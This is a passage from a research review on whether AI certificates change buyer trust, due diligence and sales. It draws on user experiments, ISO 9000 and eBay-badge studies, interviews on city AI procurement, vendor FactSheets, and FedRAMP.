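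The label had about the same effect for high-stakes systems, which screened job or university applicants, as for systems that recommended music or television series. This was unexpected because *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), the source of the scenarios, had found that people want labels more when the stakes are high. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people treat the label as a general sign of credibility and assume that the certifier has dealt with the risks. A hospital that assumed this about a management-system certificate would be wrong, but the experiments did not measure vigilance or ask participants what they would check.

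### A robo-advisor with a certificate or a proof

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, found almost no effect on trust. In their study, 520 participants in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and chose how much of it an adviser at an online bank should invest. One group had an AI adviser with no quality assurance. A second had the same AI adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a German certification body known for its car inspections. A third had the AI adviser with formal verification, a mathematical proof that software has a specified property for every possible input. The fourth had a certified human adviser.

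| FinBot's quality assurance | Trust (1–5) | Mistrust (1–5) | Feeling of understanding the adviser (1–5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.97 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certificate | 3.06 | 3.93 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Formal verification | 3.04 | 3.92 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

Trust and mistrust did not differ significantly between the three versions. The mistrust scores may come from the vigilance part of the questionnaire. If they do, they conflict with the fall in vigilance in the bacteria experiment. Mistrust had a standard deviation of 0.73. If vigilance varied as much in the bacteria experiment, certification lowered it by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect that another study could easily miss.

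The paper's title asks whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior". The differences in investment were not statistically significant either (p = 0.538 for the means and 0.417 in a rank-based test). The median investment was €15,000 higher with verification, but many participants chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices could have changed the median a lot. A rough calculation from the overall spread suggests that verification could have changed the average investment by anything from a €3,000 decrease to a €12,000 increase.

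Participants with the verified version did feel they understood the adviser significantly better than those with no assurance, although they had not seen FinBot make a single decision. A buyer who likewise feels well informed after reading a certificate might ask the seller fewer questions, but nobody has tested this.

At the end, participants learned either that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years or that it had lost 3% a year. This changed trust by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect, even though participants also read that market conditions were partly responsible. Five years of returns are weaker evidence of an adviser's quality than a proof is. Hospitals could likewise give too much weight to a colleague's success with an AI tool.

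### Why the results differ

Seals also had no general effect on trust in the 2024 study by Wischnewski and colleagues, not even, as Tausch and colleagues note, a seal that promised mathematical proof. One explanation they consider is that a seal can raise trust only up to a certain level. However, trust in the uncertified system was near the middle of the scale for FinBot (3.16 out of 5) and in the third label experiment (4.27 out of 7), so it had room to rise.

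The certifier's reputation does not explain the difference either. The label in the third experiment raised trust even though it came from an unnamed foundation, while FinBot's certificate, from one of Germany's best-known certification bodies, did not.

The difference in wording seems a better explanation. Participants who saw FinBot's certificate read that it showed compliance with standards and appropriate processes, but that it "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Those who saw the label read that a panel of experts had verified that the system met criteria for trustworthy AI. The warning may have stopped people from reading too much into the certificate.

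Researchers could show people the same certificate with and without a warning about what the auditors did not test. If the warning reduces misplaced trust, purchasing frameworks could print a one-sentence version next to each supplier's certificate.

### Choosing among good and bad AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) adapts Akerlof's market for lemons to AI in an experiment where participants' decisions earned them money. It tests the disclosure of facts about each system rather than certificates, but it shows how people use a signal that is only partly informative.

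The 330 participants each made 30 decisions: ten about possible skin cancers, ten about loan applications and ten about possibly fake hotel reviews. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about 10 US cents, for every right answer. Good systems were designed to be right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

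Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw whether each system had high or low accuracy in tests. A third of the bad systems had high test accuracy but poor training data, so they failed in actual use. Similarly, an AI tool could do well in a certifier's tests but badly on a hospital's own patients. The table shows the chance, calculated from the experiment's design, that delegating gives a right answer.

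| Bad systems out of ten | System picked at random | System picked from those with high test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Participants used the accuracy labels to avoid many of the bad systems, but the labels did not significantly change how often people delegated. With three bad systems, participants who saw the labels earned 36 more coins per ten decisions, or about 1.2 more right answers. The gain fell to 24 coins with six bad systems and to 8 with nine, and the gain of 8 could be due to chance.

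When nine systems were bad, people still delegated about a third of their decisions, with or without labels. They should have delegated none, because even the systems with high test accuracy were usually wrong. Similarly, a buyer in a market full of poor products could use certificates to choose the least bad one when it should buy nothing.

Another 30 participants faced nine bad systems and one good one, but saw both test accuracy and data quality, which together identified the good system. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although that system was right far more often than most people. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may explain this.

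These results are some evidence against the fear that people who see a reassuring label stop thinking and delegate everything to the system. They are weaker evidence about certificates, because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not state a system's accuracy. Participants also had no way to test a system before delegating to it, so the labels could not have replaced any testing.

### What people expect certifiers to do

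People may monitor a system less if they expect the certifier to keep monitoring it. *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* (Gaballah, Cetinkaya, Wischnewski and Sasse, 2026) examines what experts and lay users think of AI certification and want from it. According to OwnYourAI, both groups considered monitoring after certification crucial. The experts preferred a new check after each update, while the lay users preferred an annual review.

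A yearly review, like the surveillance audits for ISO/IEC 42001, would suit the lay users. But if a seller updates its system every month, a buyer who leaves monitoring to the certifier could use as many as eleven new versions before the certifier reviews the system again.

Neither the experts nor the lay users had much confidence in private companies as certifiers. The experts worried about conflicts of interest and marketing, and only one lay user supported having private companies certify. Private firms audit or certify under all three of the main schemes for AI sellers, so buyers who share this distrust may discount the certificates. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study on AI labels, found that the two biggest sources of trust were responsible authorities and personal experience with the system.

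### From lower vigilance to fewer tests

A lower vigilance score does not show that a certificate replaces due diligence. A hospital's safety officer might feel more relaxed about a certified tool and still test it on 1,000 past scans because hospital policy requires it.

Conversely, a wary officer may never get the chance to test a tool if the procurement template lets certified suppliers skip the technical review. A vigilance questionnaire would not detect this, because the person who wrote the template made the decision long before the officer saw the tool.

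Buyers also do different work from the participants in the bacteria experiment, who judged one answer after another and could notice mistakes as they went. A procurement team decides in advance whether two weeks of testing are worth the cost, often with a deadline and several other bids to read. A small change in attitude could matter more in that decision if it is close, or not at all if the rules determine whether to test.

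### The missing experiment

Tausch and colleagues propose that future studies include professionals, such as people who buy robo-advisors for banks. A suitable experiment would recruit people who evaluate AI suppliers for hospitals, banks or public bodies, and give them realistic bids. Researchers would randomly assign each bid no certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or an AIUC-1 certificate, and keep the rest of the bid the same. Each certificate would include its scope statement.

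Each evaluator would have 40 hours to spend on checks from a list showing the hours each one takes. A test on the hospital's own scans might take 15 hours, a security test 10, error rates by subgroup 8 and a review of the training data 6. Evaluators should be able to keep part of the value of unused hours, or they would have no reason to skip anything. The main outcomes would be the hours they spend and the checks they choose.

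Some bids should also contain a hidden fault, so that researchers could count how many faulty systems evaluators approve with and without each certificate. This would help distinguish tests that evaluators can reasonably skip from those they can't. Evaluators may lose little by skipping the security test when a system has an AIUC-1 certificate, because AIUC has already attacked the system. But if an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leads them to skip the test on local scans, they will miss a high error rate among their own patients that no auditor looked for.

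The experiment need not be very large. Suppose evaluators spend 20 hours per bid on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of two hours at the usual 5% significance level. If each evaluator sees one bid, the number needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 2² = 392

The researchers would need 784 evaluators to compare one certificate with none. About 100 would be enough if each evaluator assessed four bids, two of them certified, and the hours that one person spends on different bids had a correlation of 0.5. The supplier-choice experiment on open-source compliance recruited 105 people with experience of buying software. Evaluators who see both certified and uncertified bids may guess what the study is about, so the bids should also differ at random in price, references and other details.

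The operator of a purchasing framework could run a version of this experiment with real bids. Suppliers would upload their certificates separately, and the operator would randomly assign evaluators to see them either before or after submitting a test plan. Every evaluator would see the certificates before the final decision, so no buyer would lose information. The operator could compare the two groups' test plans and, a few months later, the hours buyers spent on tests.

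## Market data on sales, prices and quality of certified firms

There seems to be no published study of whether an AI certificate raises its holder's prices, sales or chance of winning a contract. There also seem to be no event studies of ISO/IEC 42001, which would track companies' share prices around the time they announce their certification. Researchers have market data on older certificates, including ISO 9000 for quality management and the badges that eBay gives to reliable sellers. Holders of those certificates often did better than similar sellers, but part of the gain may have come from better-run factories rather than from buyers who preferred the certificate.

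### AI certificates

*CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, cites two studies of organisations that adopted ISO/IEC 42001, one in logistics and one in clinical settings. According to its summary, the organisations gained in resilience, reputation and customer trust. Customers may trust a company more without giving it more contracts, so these results provide little evidence on whether certified firms earn a premium.

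Promoters of certification are more confident. IEEE's *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage* advertises the engineering association's AI ethics certificate and promises holders an advantage in major markets. The World Economic Forum (2025) writes that procurement teams in healthcare, infrastructure and government increasingly demand evidence of certification. If they are right, firms' sales should rise after certification, and researchers could measure the increase.

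An event study would be a cheap start, because listed companies announce their certificates on known dates. For example, the advertising technology company Integral Ad Science announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers its use of AI in one product, Quality Attention. News Quantified, a feed for investors, carried the news alongside data on the share price. Researchers would collect many such announcements and work out the abnormal return for each, meaning the part of the share's movement that the wider market does not explain:

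AR = R − (α + βM)

R is the share's return on the day, M is the market's return, and α and β describe how the share usually moves with the market. If α is 0 and β is 1.2, a share that gains 2% on a day when the market gains 1% has an abnormal return of 2% − 1.2% = 0.8%.

Shares move for many other reasons, so researchers need a lot of announcements to see a small effect. Suppose abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of half a point, researchers would need:

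n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 0.5² ≈ 282

Singh estimated that just over 350 organisations held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in April 2026, and many of them have no listed shares. A study of share prices would therefore struggle to detect a gain of this size for now. It could not detect the effect on a company like Microsoft, whose share price hardly depends on one certificate.

Researchers studied 111 announcements of certification to ISO/IEC 27001, an older standard for how organisations manage information security. Share prices rose by more than chance would easily explain, and the reaction varied with the company's industry, size and date of certification. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may have expected fewer security breaches rather than more customers, or taken the announcement as a sign of competent management. Some companies may also time their announcements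 to coincide with other good news.

### Why certified companies may grow faster anyway

Suppose 100 companies sell AI tools, and buyers ignore certificates. Half of the companies are well run and grow by 12% a year, while the other half are badly run and grow by 4%. Forty of the well-run companies get certified, since they already keep good records, but only ten of the badly run ones do. On average, certified companies then grow by 10.4% and uncertified ones by 5.6%. Because of this selection bias, a certifier could truthfully advertise that its clients grow almost twice as fast as uncertified companies, even though certification had no effect on their growth.

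Researchers can correct for this by matching each certified company with an uncertified one that looked the same before certification. In this example, matching companies by past growth means comparing 12% with 12% and 4% with 4%, so the gap disappears. Researchers can also compare each company's growth before and after certification. A well-run company grew by 12% both before and after, so the measured effect is again zero.

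Both methods go wrong if something else changes at the same time. A company that hires a better chief executive may get certified and win more customers in the same year, though its sales would have risen even without the certificate. Researchers can avoid this problem when a government or marketplace suddenly changes who qualifies for a certificate or how much protection buyers have without one. Individual sellers don't cause such a change, so a jump in sales on that date is much harder to attribute to something like a new chief executive.

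### ISO 9000 and profits

*The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005) matched certified firms with similar uncertified ones and compared their finances before and after certification. ISO 9000 is a family of standards for how a company manages quality, and companies now certify against one of them, ISO 9001. Among standards with good financial data, ISO 9000 is the most similar to ISO/IEC 42001. The study began with 7,238 listed American manufacturers and their accounts for 1987 to 1997. Of these, 1,103 received a certificate, and 554 of those had both usable accounts and suitable matches.

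Companies typically take 6 to 18 months to prepare for certification, so the researchers matched them as they were two years before they got the certificate. In the main comparison, a match had to be in the same industry, with between half and twice the certified company's assets. Its return on assets (operating income divided by assets) had to be within 10% of the certified company's. The researchers then calculated:

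abnormal performance = change at the certified company − change at its match

If a certified company's return rises from 15% to 16% while the matched company's return falls from 15% to 13%, the certified company's abnormal performance is 1 − (−2) = 3 percentage points.

By the third year after certification, abnormal performance averaged 3.94 percentage points. Certified companies had started with a return of about 15.7%, so their gain relative to their matches was about a quarter of that starting return. Corbett and colleagues think the gain is so large that factors other than certification probably contributed. The median was lower, at 2.58 points. The average also depended heavily on how they chose the matches, ranging from 2.34 to 8.98 points across the six methods they tried, though it was statistically significant every time.

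The third-year figures cover only 147 of the 554 companies. The accounts end in 1997, so companies certified after 1994 have no third year. The long-run result therefore describes early adopters, which held the certificate when fewer competitors had one, and may overstate the gain for companies certified later.

In many cases the certified companies improved only slightly while the companies they were matched with declined. Because the sample shrank, Corbett and colleagues conclude with some caution that the certificate helped companies qualify for business rather than win it. They find this unsurprising, since any competitor can adopt a public standard.

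Auditors certified individual sites, but the financial accounts covered whole companies. If a manufacturer certified one factory out of twenty, any effect on that factory would barely show in the company's results. Studies of AI certificates would face the same problem when a seller's scope statement covers only one of its twenty products.

### Better factories or keener buyers

Corbett and colleagues attribute most of the profit gain at certified companies to productivity, whereas a certification premium would come from buyers. By the third year, the cost of making goods, as a share of sales, had fallen by 3.28 percentage points more at certified companies than at their matches. Sales growth increased around the time of certification, but the gain over the whole period was not statistically significant. Profits also improved relative to the matched companies in the year leading up to certification,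 and the main comparison shows no further significant year-on-year gain afterwards. This timing is consistent with companies improving their production to pass an audit.

Higher prices could also explain why costs fell as a share of sales, since a company that charges more for the same goods spends a smaller share of its sales on making them. If the cost of each item had stayed the same, a price rise of about 5.5% would account for the entire drop from 63.03% to 59.75% (63.03/59.75 ≈ 1.055). Over the five years, the median certified company's sales grew about 5 points more than its match's, which is what such a price rise would produce, but the sales data are too noisy to rule out chance. The accounts contain no prices, so certified companies may have charged a modest premium.

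Earlier findings on ISO 9000 are mixed. Corbett and colleagues cite Heras, Dick and Casadesús, who found that more profitable companies in the Basque region were more likely to seek certification but did not become more profitable as a result. The certified companies' higher profits therefore reflect selection bias, with no sign of a premium from certification. Corbett and colleagues also cite an event study by Docking and Dowen, in which share prices rose when small American companies announced their first certificate but did not respond when larger companies did. Investors probably knew less about the small companies and so learned more from the certificate.

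Terlaak and King (2006) tested whether buyers use ISO 9000 certification as a signal of quality they cannot see. They found that certified American factories grew faster after certification, and that the effect was larger in industries where buyers had more difficulty judging suppliers. Better production alone would not obviously explain this difference, because cutting defects should help a factory in either kind of industry. This is the best reason in the ISO 9000 literature to expect a premium for certified AI sellers, whose buyers can see very little for themselves.

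In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared California employers that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. Adopters were less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and pay. Since pay rose too, either buyers or better production must have brought in money that the companies shared with their staff. The data do not easily show which, and, as is common in such studies, companies that already planned to expand may have sought certification first.

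*Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026), a paper on how to value company data, cites a 2008 version of Levine and Toffel's work for the claim that certified manufacturers earn price premiums of 15 to 35%. Levine and Toffel's published results cover sales, employment, pay and injuries, but not prices. An AI seller that assumed a 15% premium in its business case would be relying on a number with no visible support.

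### eBay's seller badge

On eBay, researchers can observe the same seller offering the same item with and without a certificate. In September 2009 the company's British site began giving some sellers a "Top-rated" badge. To qualify, a seller needed at least 100 transactions or £2,000 of sales in the past year, at least 98% positive feedback and very few low ratings. eBay rechecked these figures on the 20th of each month and immediately added or removed badges.

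Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, compared eBay listings from the same seller, with the same title and usually the same price, from periods when the seller did and did not have the badge. Their 2014 working paper covers 16.3 million listings by 22,801 sellers. About 27% of unbadged listings ended in a sale, and the badge raised that chance by 7%, to roughly 29%. The 7% excludes the extra sales that badged listings gained from better placement in eBay's search results.

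Buyers would have paid about 7% more, or a median of £0.89, for the same item from a seller with the badge. Sellers did not raise their prices when they gained the badge, so they benefited through extra sales instead. A seller whose service had slipped might lose the badge and customers at the same time, which would exaggerate the badge's effect. But the estimate barely changed when the researchers looked only at the ten days before and after a seller gained or lost the badge, when most sellers would have had little time to change anything else.

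The badge's effect was about 50% greater in product categories where few listings had one than in those where many did, and 45% greater for sellers with relatively little customer feedback than for those with a lot. Akerlof's account of brands and licences implies that a certificate should matter more for an unknown seller, and the feedback result is good evidence that it does, at least for household goods. If AI buyers behave similarly, a start-up would gain more from a certificate than a famous company would, and the gain would shrink as certificates became common.

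Some of the extra sales came at the expense of other sellers. When the share of badged listings in an eBay category rose by 10 percentage points, an unbadged seller's chance of a sale fell by 0.4 points. In the label experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, the unlabelled system was at a disadvantage, but on eBay the sellers that already had the badge lost almost twice as much as unbadged sellers, as the badge now distinguished them less. An AI company that advertises itself as the first certified firm in its field should expect the advantage to fade as competitors become certified.

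Hui and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, studied the effect of introducing a buyer protection programme on eBay's American site. In an earlier version of the work, which Elfenbein and colleagues cite, the badge had less effect once the programme was in place. A buyer who can get a refund has less need to know in advance whether the seller is reliable. By the same logic, an AI seller that accepts contractual liability for errors might gain less from a certificate. The comparison is limited because a refund cannot make up for some AI errors, such as a missed tumour.

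The badge should also be more informative than AI certificates, because eBay awards it automatically from customers' ratings and the seller neither chooses nor pays an auditor. It is closer to the outcome-based certificate that Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose than to ISO/IEC 42001. Even if buyers are wise to pay 7% more for evidence that a seller's last few hundred customers were satisfied, it might be unwise to pay that much for evidence that the seller has a procedure for measuring satisfaction.

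### Whether certified sellers were better

Higher sales show that buyers valued a certificate, but they could have been wrong to value it. Some public grading schemes did improve quality. According to Elfenbein and colleagues, Jin and Leslie found that food-related illness fell after Los Angeles introduced hygiene report cards for restaurants. Inspectors graded the kitchens directly, and customers could respond to a bad grade by eating elsewhere.

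The same review describes a less welcome response to grading, found by Dranove and colleagues. New York's report cards could lead hospitals to turn away very sick patients who might have worsened their results. A seller of diagnostic AI has a similar incentive to leave blurred scans and rare conditions out of its tests. Its published error rate would fall without any improvement in the product, and the figure would be least useful to the hospitals with the most difficult patients.

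TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices, and websites displayed its seal to reassure visitors. Edelman (2011) compared certified websites with uncertified ones and found adverse selection, meaning that the certified sites were less trustworthy. An untrustworthy site has more need to reassure visitors, and a certifier that checks little will not keep it out.

An invented example shows how this can happen even if most holders are honest. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 websites misuse their customers' data. If 20% of the bad sites buy a seal but only 8% of the good ones do, 86 sites are certified and 10 of them are bad. That makes about 12% of certified sites bad, compared with 4% of uncertified ones (40 out of 914), so a visitor who picks a site because of its seal almost triples the risk. Signalling theory requires certification to be easier for good sellers, but in this example the bad ones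 had the stronger reason to buy it.

Nobody has shown that AI certificates attract less trustworthy sellers. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit takes far more work than filling in a form on a website, which should deter some sellers that only want a badge. But a company with a recent scandal may be more eager to get certified than one with a good reputation. Researchers could check by testing certified and uncertified products in the same category on the same data, without telling the testers which products are certified.

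A certified company may also fail to follow the standard in its daily work. Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001, and found that those that did not follow the standard in daily practice had worse environmental performance than those that did. A study that combines both groups will find a weak average effect, even if the standard works well for companies that follow it.

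Corbett and colleagues mention similar reports that some companies took the principles of ISO 9000 seriously while others did the minimum to pass. They cite a survey by Naveh and Marcus in which companies that went beyond the standard's requirements got more value from it. They also cite Andrews and colleagues, who found noticeable differences in how auditors interpreted ISO 14001. Companies certified to the same standard may therefore differ considerably, even when every auditor is honest. For AI, a 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). It may make audits more uniform, but it cannot ensure that companies follow their procedures after an audit.

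A buyer can check for this problem fairly easily. ISO/IEC 42001 requires certified organisations to assess their AI systems' impact, so a hospital could ask for the last three assessments and compare their dates with the seller's release dates. If the seller released ten versions last year and wrote all three assessments in the month before its audit, the certificate is weak evidence of how the seller normally works.

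### What carries over to AI

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42001 shares its basic structure with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001. An AI company that prepares for certification may therefore improve in the way manufacturers seem to have. It might find an abandoned model that still handles customer requests, or write down a testing routine that only one engineer knew. Such changes would help the company even if no buyer asked to see the certificate.

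Like buyers of factory parts and used goods, AI buyers struggle to judge quality before they buy, and in some respects their problem is worse because feedback can be much slower. An eBay customer knows within a week whether the parcel arrived and the item works, and the next customer can read the review. A bank may need years to learn that a credit model rejects good borrowers, because it never sees whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Buyers with so little feedback should value a credible certificate more, but they will also take longer to notice if it isn't credible.

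The premium measured for eBay's badge may be too high an estimate for ISO/IEC 42001, because AI products can change often between audits. A manufacturer that documents how it makes a valve can make the same valve for years, so a yearly audit of the process is evidence about every valve it ships. An AI seller can replace the model behind its product overnight, perhaps with one from another company that no auditor has examined. eBay rechecked sellers every month against new customer ratings, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, with annual visits.

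One buyer's good experience with a valve or an eBay parcel is a fair guide to the next buyer's, but an AI product's quality depends on each buyer's data. Buyers who understand this should pay a smaller premium for a general certificate than the one in the eBay data, and more for a certificate based on tests with patients like theirs. Otherwise, they may pay the full premium for a certificate that is much less useful to them.

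Researchers could measure the premium from AI certification directly with public tender records, if they can get losing bids as well as winning ones. They would track each seller's success rate before and after certification and compare it with that of similar sellers that were not certified at the time. They would also need to separate tenders that required a certificate from those that left it optional. If a seller's success rate in optional tenders rose from 25% to 30%, researchers would need roughly 1,250 bids from before certification and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. No single AI seller bids that often, so they would have to pool records from many sellers and public buyers.

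## Government purchasing: interviews, vendor documents and mandatory certificates

Much of the AI that American cities acquire would not appear in tender records. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities and found that cities acquire most AI without a formal tender. Staff buy a subscription with a city purchasing card, accept a free or donated tool, or "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated.

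City rules exempt cheap purchases from review on the assumption that a small price means a small risk, which is often wrong for AI. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor. A certificate requirement in a city's tender template doesn't affect cheap purchases, but a separate AI review can cover both cheap and free tools. Three of the seven cities had set one up.

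### What cities examined

When cities did hold a tender, IT staff typically checked the product's security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other software. They rarely asked whether an AI system did what the vendor promised, or whether it had been trained on data like the city's. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give wrong answers. Cities also often could not test systems before signing a contract, because vendors kept them behind a paywall.

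In cities that do not already test the AI systems they buy, the greater danger may be that a certificate makes it seem unnecessary to start, since there are no existing tests for it to replace.

Some cities asked vendors for performance figures but did not know how to interpret them. A privacy specialist said her department asks for a model's R-squared, which measures how much of the variation in outcomes the model explains, but has no way to tell whether the figure is good. Vendors also calculate their figures on their own private datasets. A tool that scores 95% on easy cases may be worse than one that scores 88% on hard cases, but a city that sees only the two percentages will probably pick the first.

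Participating employees wanted someone else to vet AI systems for them, for instance through third-party certification. They also wanted clear thresholds for acceptable accuracy and error rates. ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 contain no such thresholds, so a city that requires either will still lack them.

Many vendors refused to provide basic information, often citing intellectual property, and some would not break down accuracy by demographic group. In a city where every AI purchase must pass a review, an IT director turned down a vendor that called basic performance data "proprietary". Elsewhere, reviewers could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards. A certificate requirement would probably fail in the same way if nobody had the authority to enforce it.

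The researchers found their first cities through professional contacts, and the sample leans towards large ones. Small cities probably have even less capacity to examine AI. Because the interviews were not about certificates, they describe the conditions in which a city would use a certificate, not the effect the certificate would have.

### What vendors disclosed on the GovAI FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition, which has more than 600 public bodies as members, created the AI FactSheet to get more information from vendors. The form has 23 open-ended questions about matters such as training data, performance and intended use. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the forms from 1 to 3 with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology,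 an advocacy group.

Vendors did best at describing their product's purpose and limits, for which 16 of the 39 forms got the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score and 10 the middle one. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods".

On performance, 21 of the 39 forms gave no results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. None got the top score, which required both results and a detailed account of the testing. One typical answer was "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Another vendor reported that its chatbot for office staff had 79.5% precision, below its target of 90%. That is unusually candid, but a city would still need to know what questions the vendor used in testing and whether city staff ask similar ones.

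Some vendors answered the performance question by citing business benefits, such as a 70 to 90% cut in the time it takes to write a report. A police department might care about that figure, but it would also need to know how many of the faster reports contain mistakes.

The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising. Vendors also fear that competitors will obtain their answers through public-records requests. Many vendors build on another company's model and do not know what data went into it. An auditor assessing such a vendor for a certificate would lack the same information unless the model's developer cooperated.

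Not every buyer wanted technical detail. A finance specialist in a small city reported caring only about how the AI solves the problem, not about the programming. Buyers like this may find a certificate especially attractive because they can use it without understanding the system.

The scores involve judgement, and everyone in the study had chosen to work with the coalition. Vendors that avoid it may disclose less.

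### SOC 2 and ISO standards as rough guides

According to Kuehnert and colleagues, agencies often treat SOC 2 or ISO standards as rough signs that a vendor follows basic good practice, partly because no comparable certificates exist for a model's behaviour, its bias or its suitability for a particular job. This is some of the most direct evidence available on how public buyers of AI use certificates, but it is limited because the paper does not count the agencies that rely on these standards, name the ISO standards or compare purchases with and without certificates.

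The finding shows that agencies rely on certificates where better evidence is missing. The researchers trace this gap to vendors' legal worries, commercial interests and limited knowledge of their own suppliers, and the finding does not show that certificates caused it.

A SOC 2 report displaces technical due diligence if an agency that didn't ask for a chatbot's error rate would have asked had there been no report. Researchers could test for this by giving procurement staff the same incomplete FactSheet, adding a SOC 2 report for half of them, and comparing how many follow-up questions each group asks about performance.

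### A badge for good answers

The researchers also asked vendors and agencies about a possible badge. Reviewers would score each FactSheet, and a higher score would earn a better badge, with benefits such as a preferred listing in the coalition's marketplace or faster contracts. The researchers also asked agencies what a vendor should have to document to get a "GovAI Stamp of Approval". The paper does not report what people thought of either idea, so it provides no evidence that badges would work.

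It does advise the coalition not to base its quality certification solely on FactSheets. This seems right, because the coalition's reviews mainly check whether a form is complete. A vendor with a poor product can fill in 23 boxes as easily as a vendor with a good one, so the badge would not meet Spence's condition that a signal must be easier for good sellers to send than for bad ones.

A badge could also make vendors less honest. One privacy specialist described a vendor that gave imperfect but sincere answers because it trusted the agency and knew the form "wasn't a 'gotcha'". If the vendor would lose its badge by admitting a weakness, it would have a reason to hide the weakness. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest using the forms to start a conversation, then adding independent audits, trials and the experience of other governments that have bought the product.

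### FedRAMP and the reuse of one assessment

Governments have required proof of security from technology suppliers for years. Two of these mandates show the effects of making a certificate compulsory, but both concern security in general, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

The first is the US government's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011 and covers cloud services. An independent assessor checks a provider's security controls against a federal baseline. A federal agency can then authorise the service, and other agencies can reuse the assessment when they make their own decisions. A FedRAMP authorisation is a government decision rather than a certificate, but other agencies can use it much as they would use a certificate.

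Agencies have often reused these authorisations. A bill in the U.S. Congress cites 239 authorised providers at the end of fiscal year 2021 and more than 2,700 cases of reuse, or about 11 per provider. If each reuse replaced even part of a separate security assessment, agencies avoided a lot of duplicated work. The count does not measure how carefully agencies read the existing assessment before relying on it.

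GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, found that 24 large agencies increased their use of authorisations by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023. Nine agencies still reported using cloud services without the required authorisation. A mandate does not guarantee that every purchase complies, even in a government with central rules and auditors.

GAO also asked six agencies and 13 providers what an authorisation had cost them. Their estimates ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, partly because they counted different things. Providers complained that assessors were inconsistent and that it was hard to find an agency to sponsor them. Agencies said they lacked staff and money, and that providers arrived unprepared. Both had trouble getting timely responses from others in the process.

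The programme has since tried to speed up. FedRAMP's timeline reports a record 144 authorisations in fiscal year 2025 and the end of its backlog. That total may include the initial 12 authorisations from the first pilot of 20x, a more automated route, which received 26 submissions. The second pilot added requirements meant to simplify reuse by agencies (FedRAMP, 2025). Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* (2026) describes a proposal to let some providers apply without a sponsor if they submit everything by 16 December 2026. *FedRAMP News in 2026* (2026), from the cloud company Knox Systems, reports that new rules combining the old and new routes took effect in June.

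Faster approval is an improvement only if the assessments remain sound. In March 2026 ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had authorised GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data, although FedRAMP's own reviewers had recorded a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". *On Microsoft’s Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier on Security, 2026) includes extracts reporting that Microsoft had for years failed to explain fully how it protects data as it moves between servers. Such a decision matters more when the assessment is reused, because any errors in it affect every agency that relies on it.

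### FedRAMP's fast track for AI

In August 2025 FedRAMP, a programme run by GSA, began to give priority to conversational AI services that federal staff would use routinely (GSA, 2025). To qualify, a service must have features such as single sign-on and control over what each user can access (FedRAMP, 2025). The provider must keep each customer's data separate, sell through an existing government purchasing schedule and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. It must also show demand from at least five large agencies or have a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. The first service on the priority list was OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise.

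None of the criteria concerns how often the AI gives wrong answers. An agency that wants a chatbot to explain benefit rules could reasonably rely on the authorisation for much of its security review, but it would still have to ask the chatbot a few hundred questions about the rules and check the answers.

### Cyber Essentials and the British mandate

Cyber Essentials, the British certificate that the NHS required from suppliers of chest-imaging AI, covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malware and prompt security updates. At the basic level, suppliers assess themselves and a certification body reviews their answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the supplier's systems.

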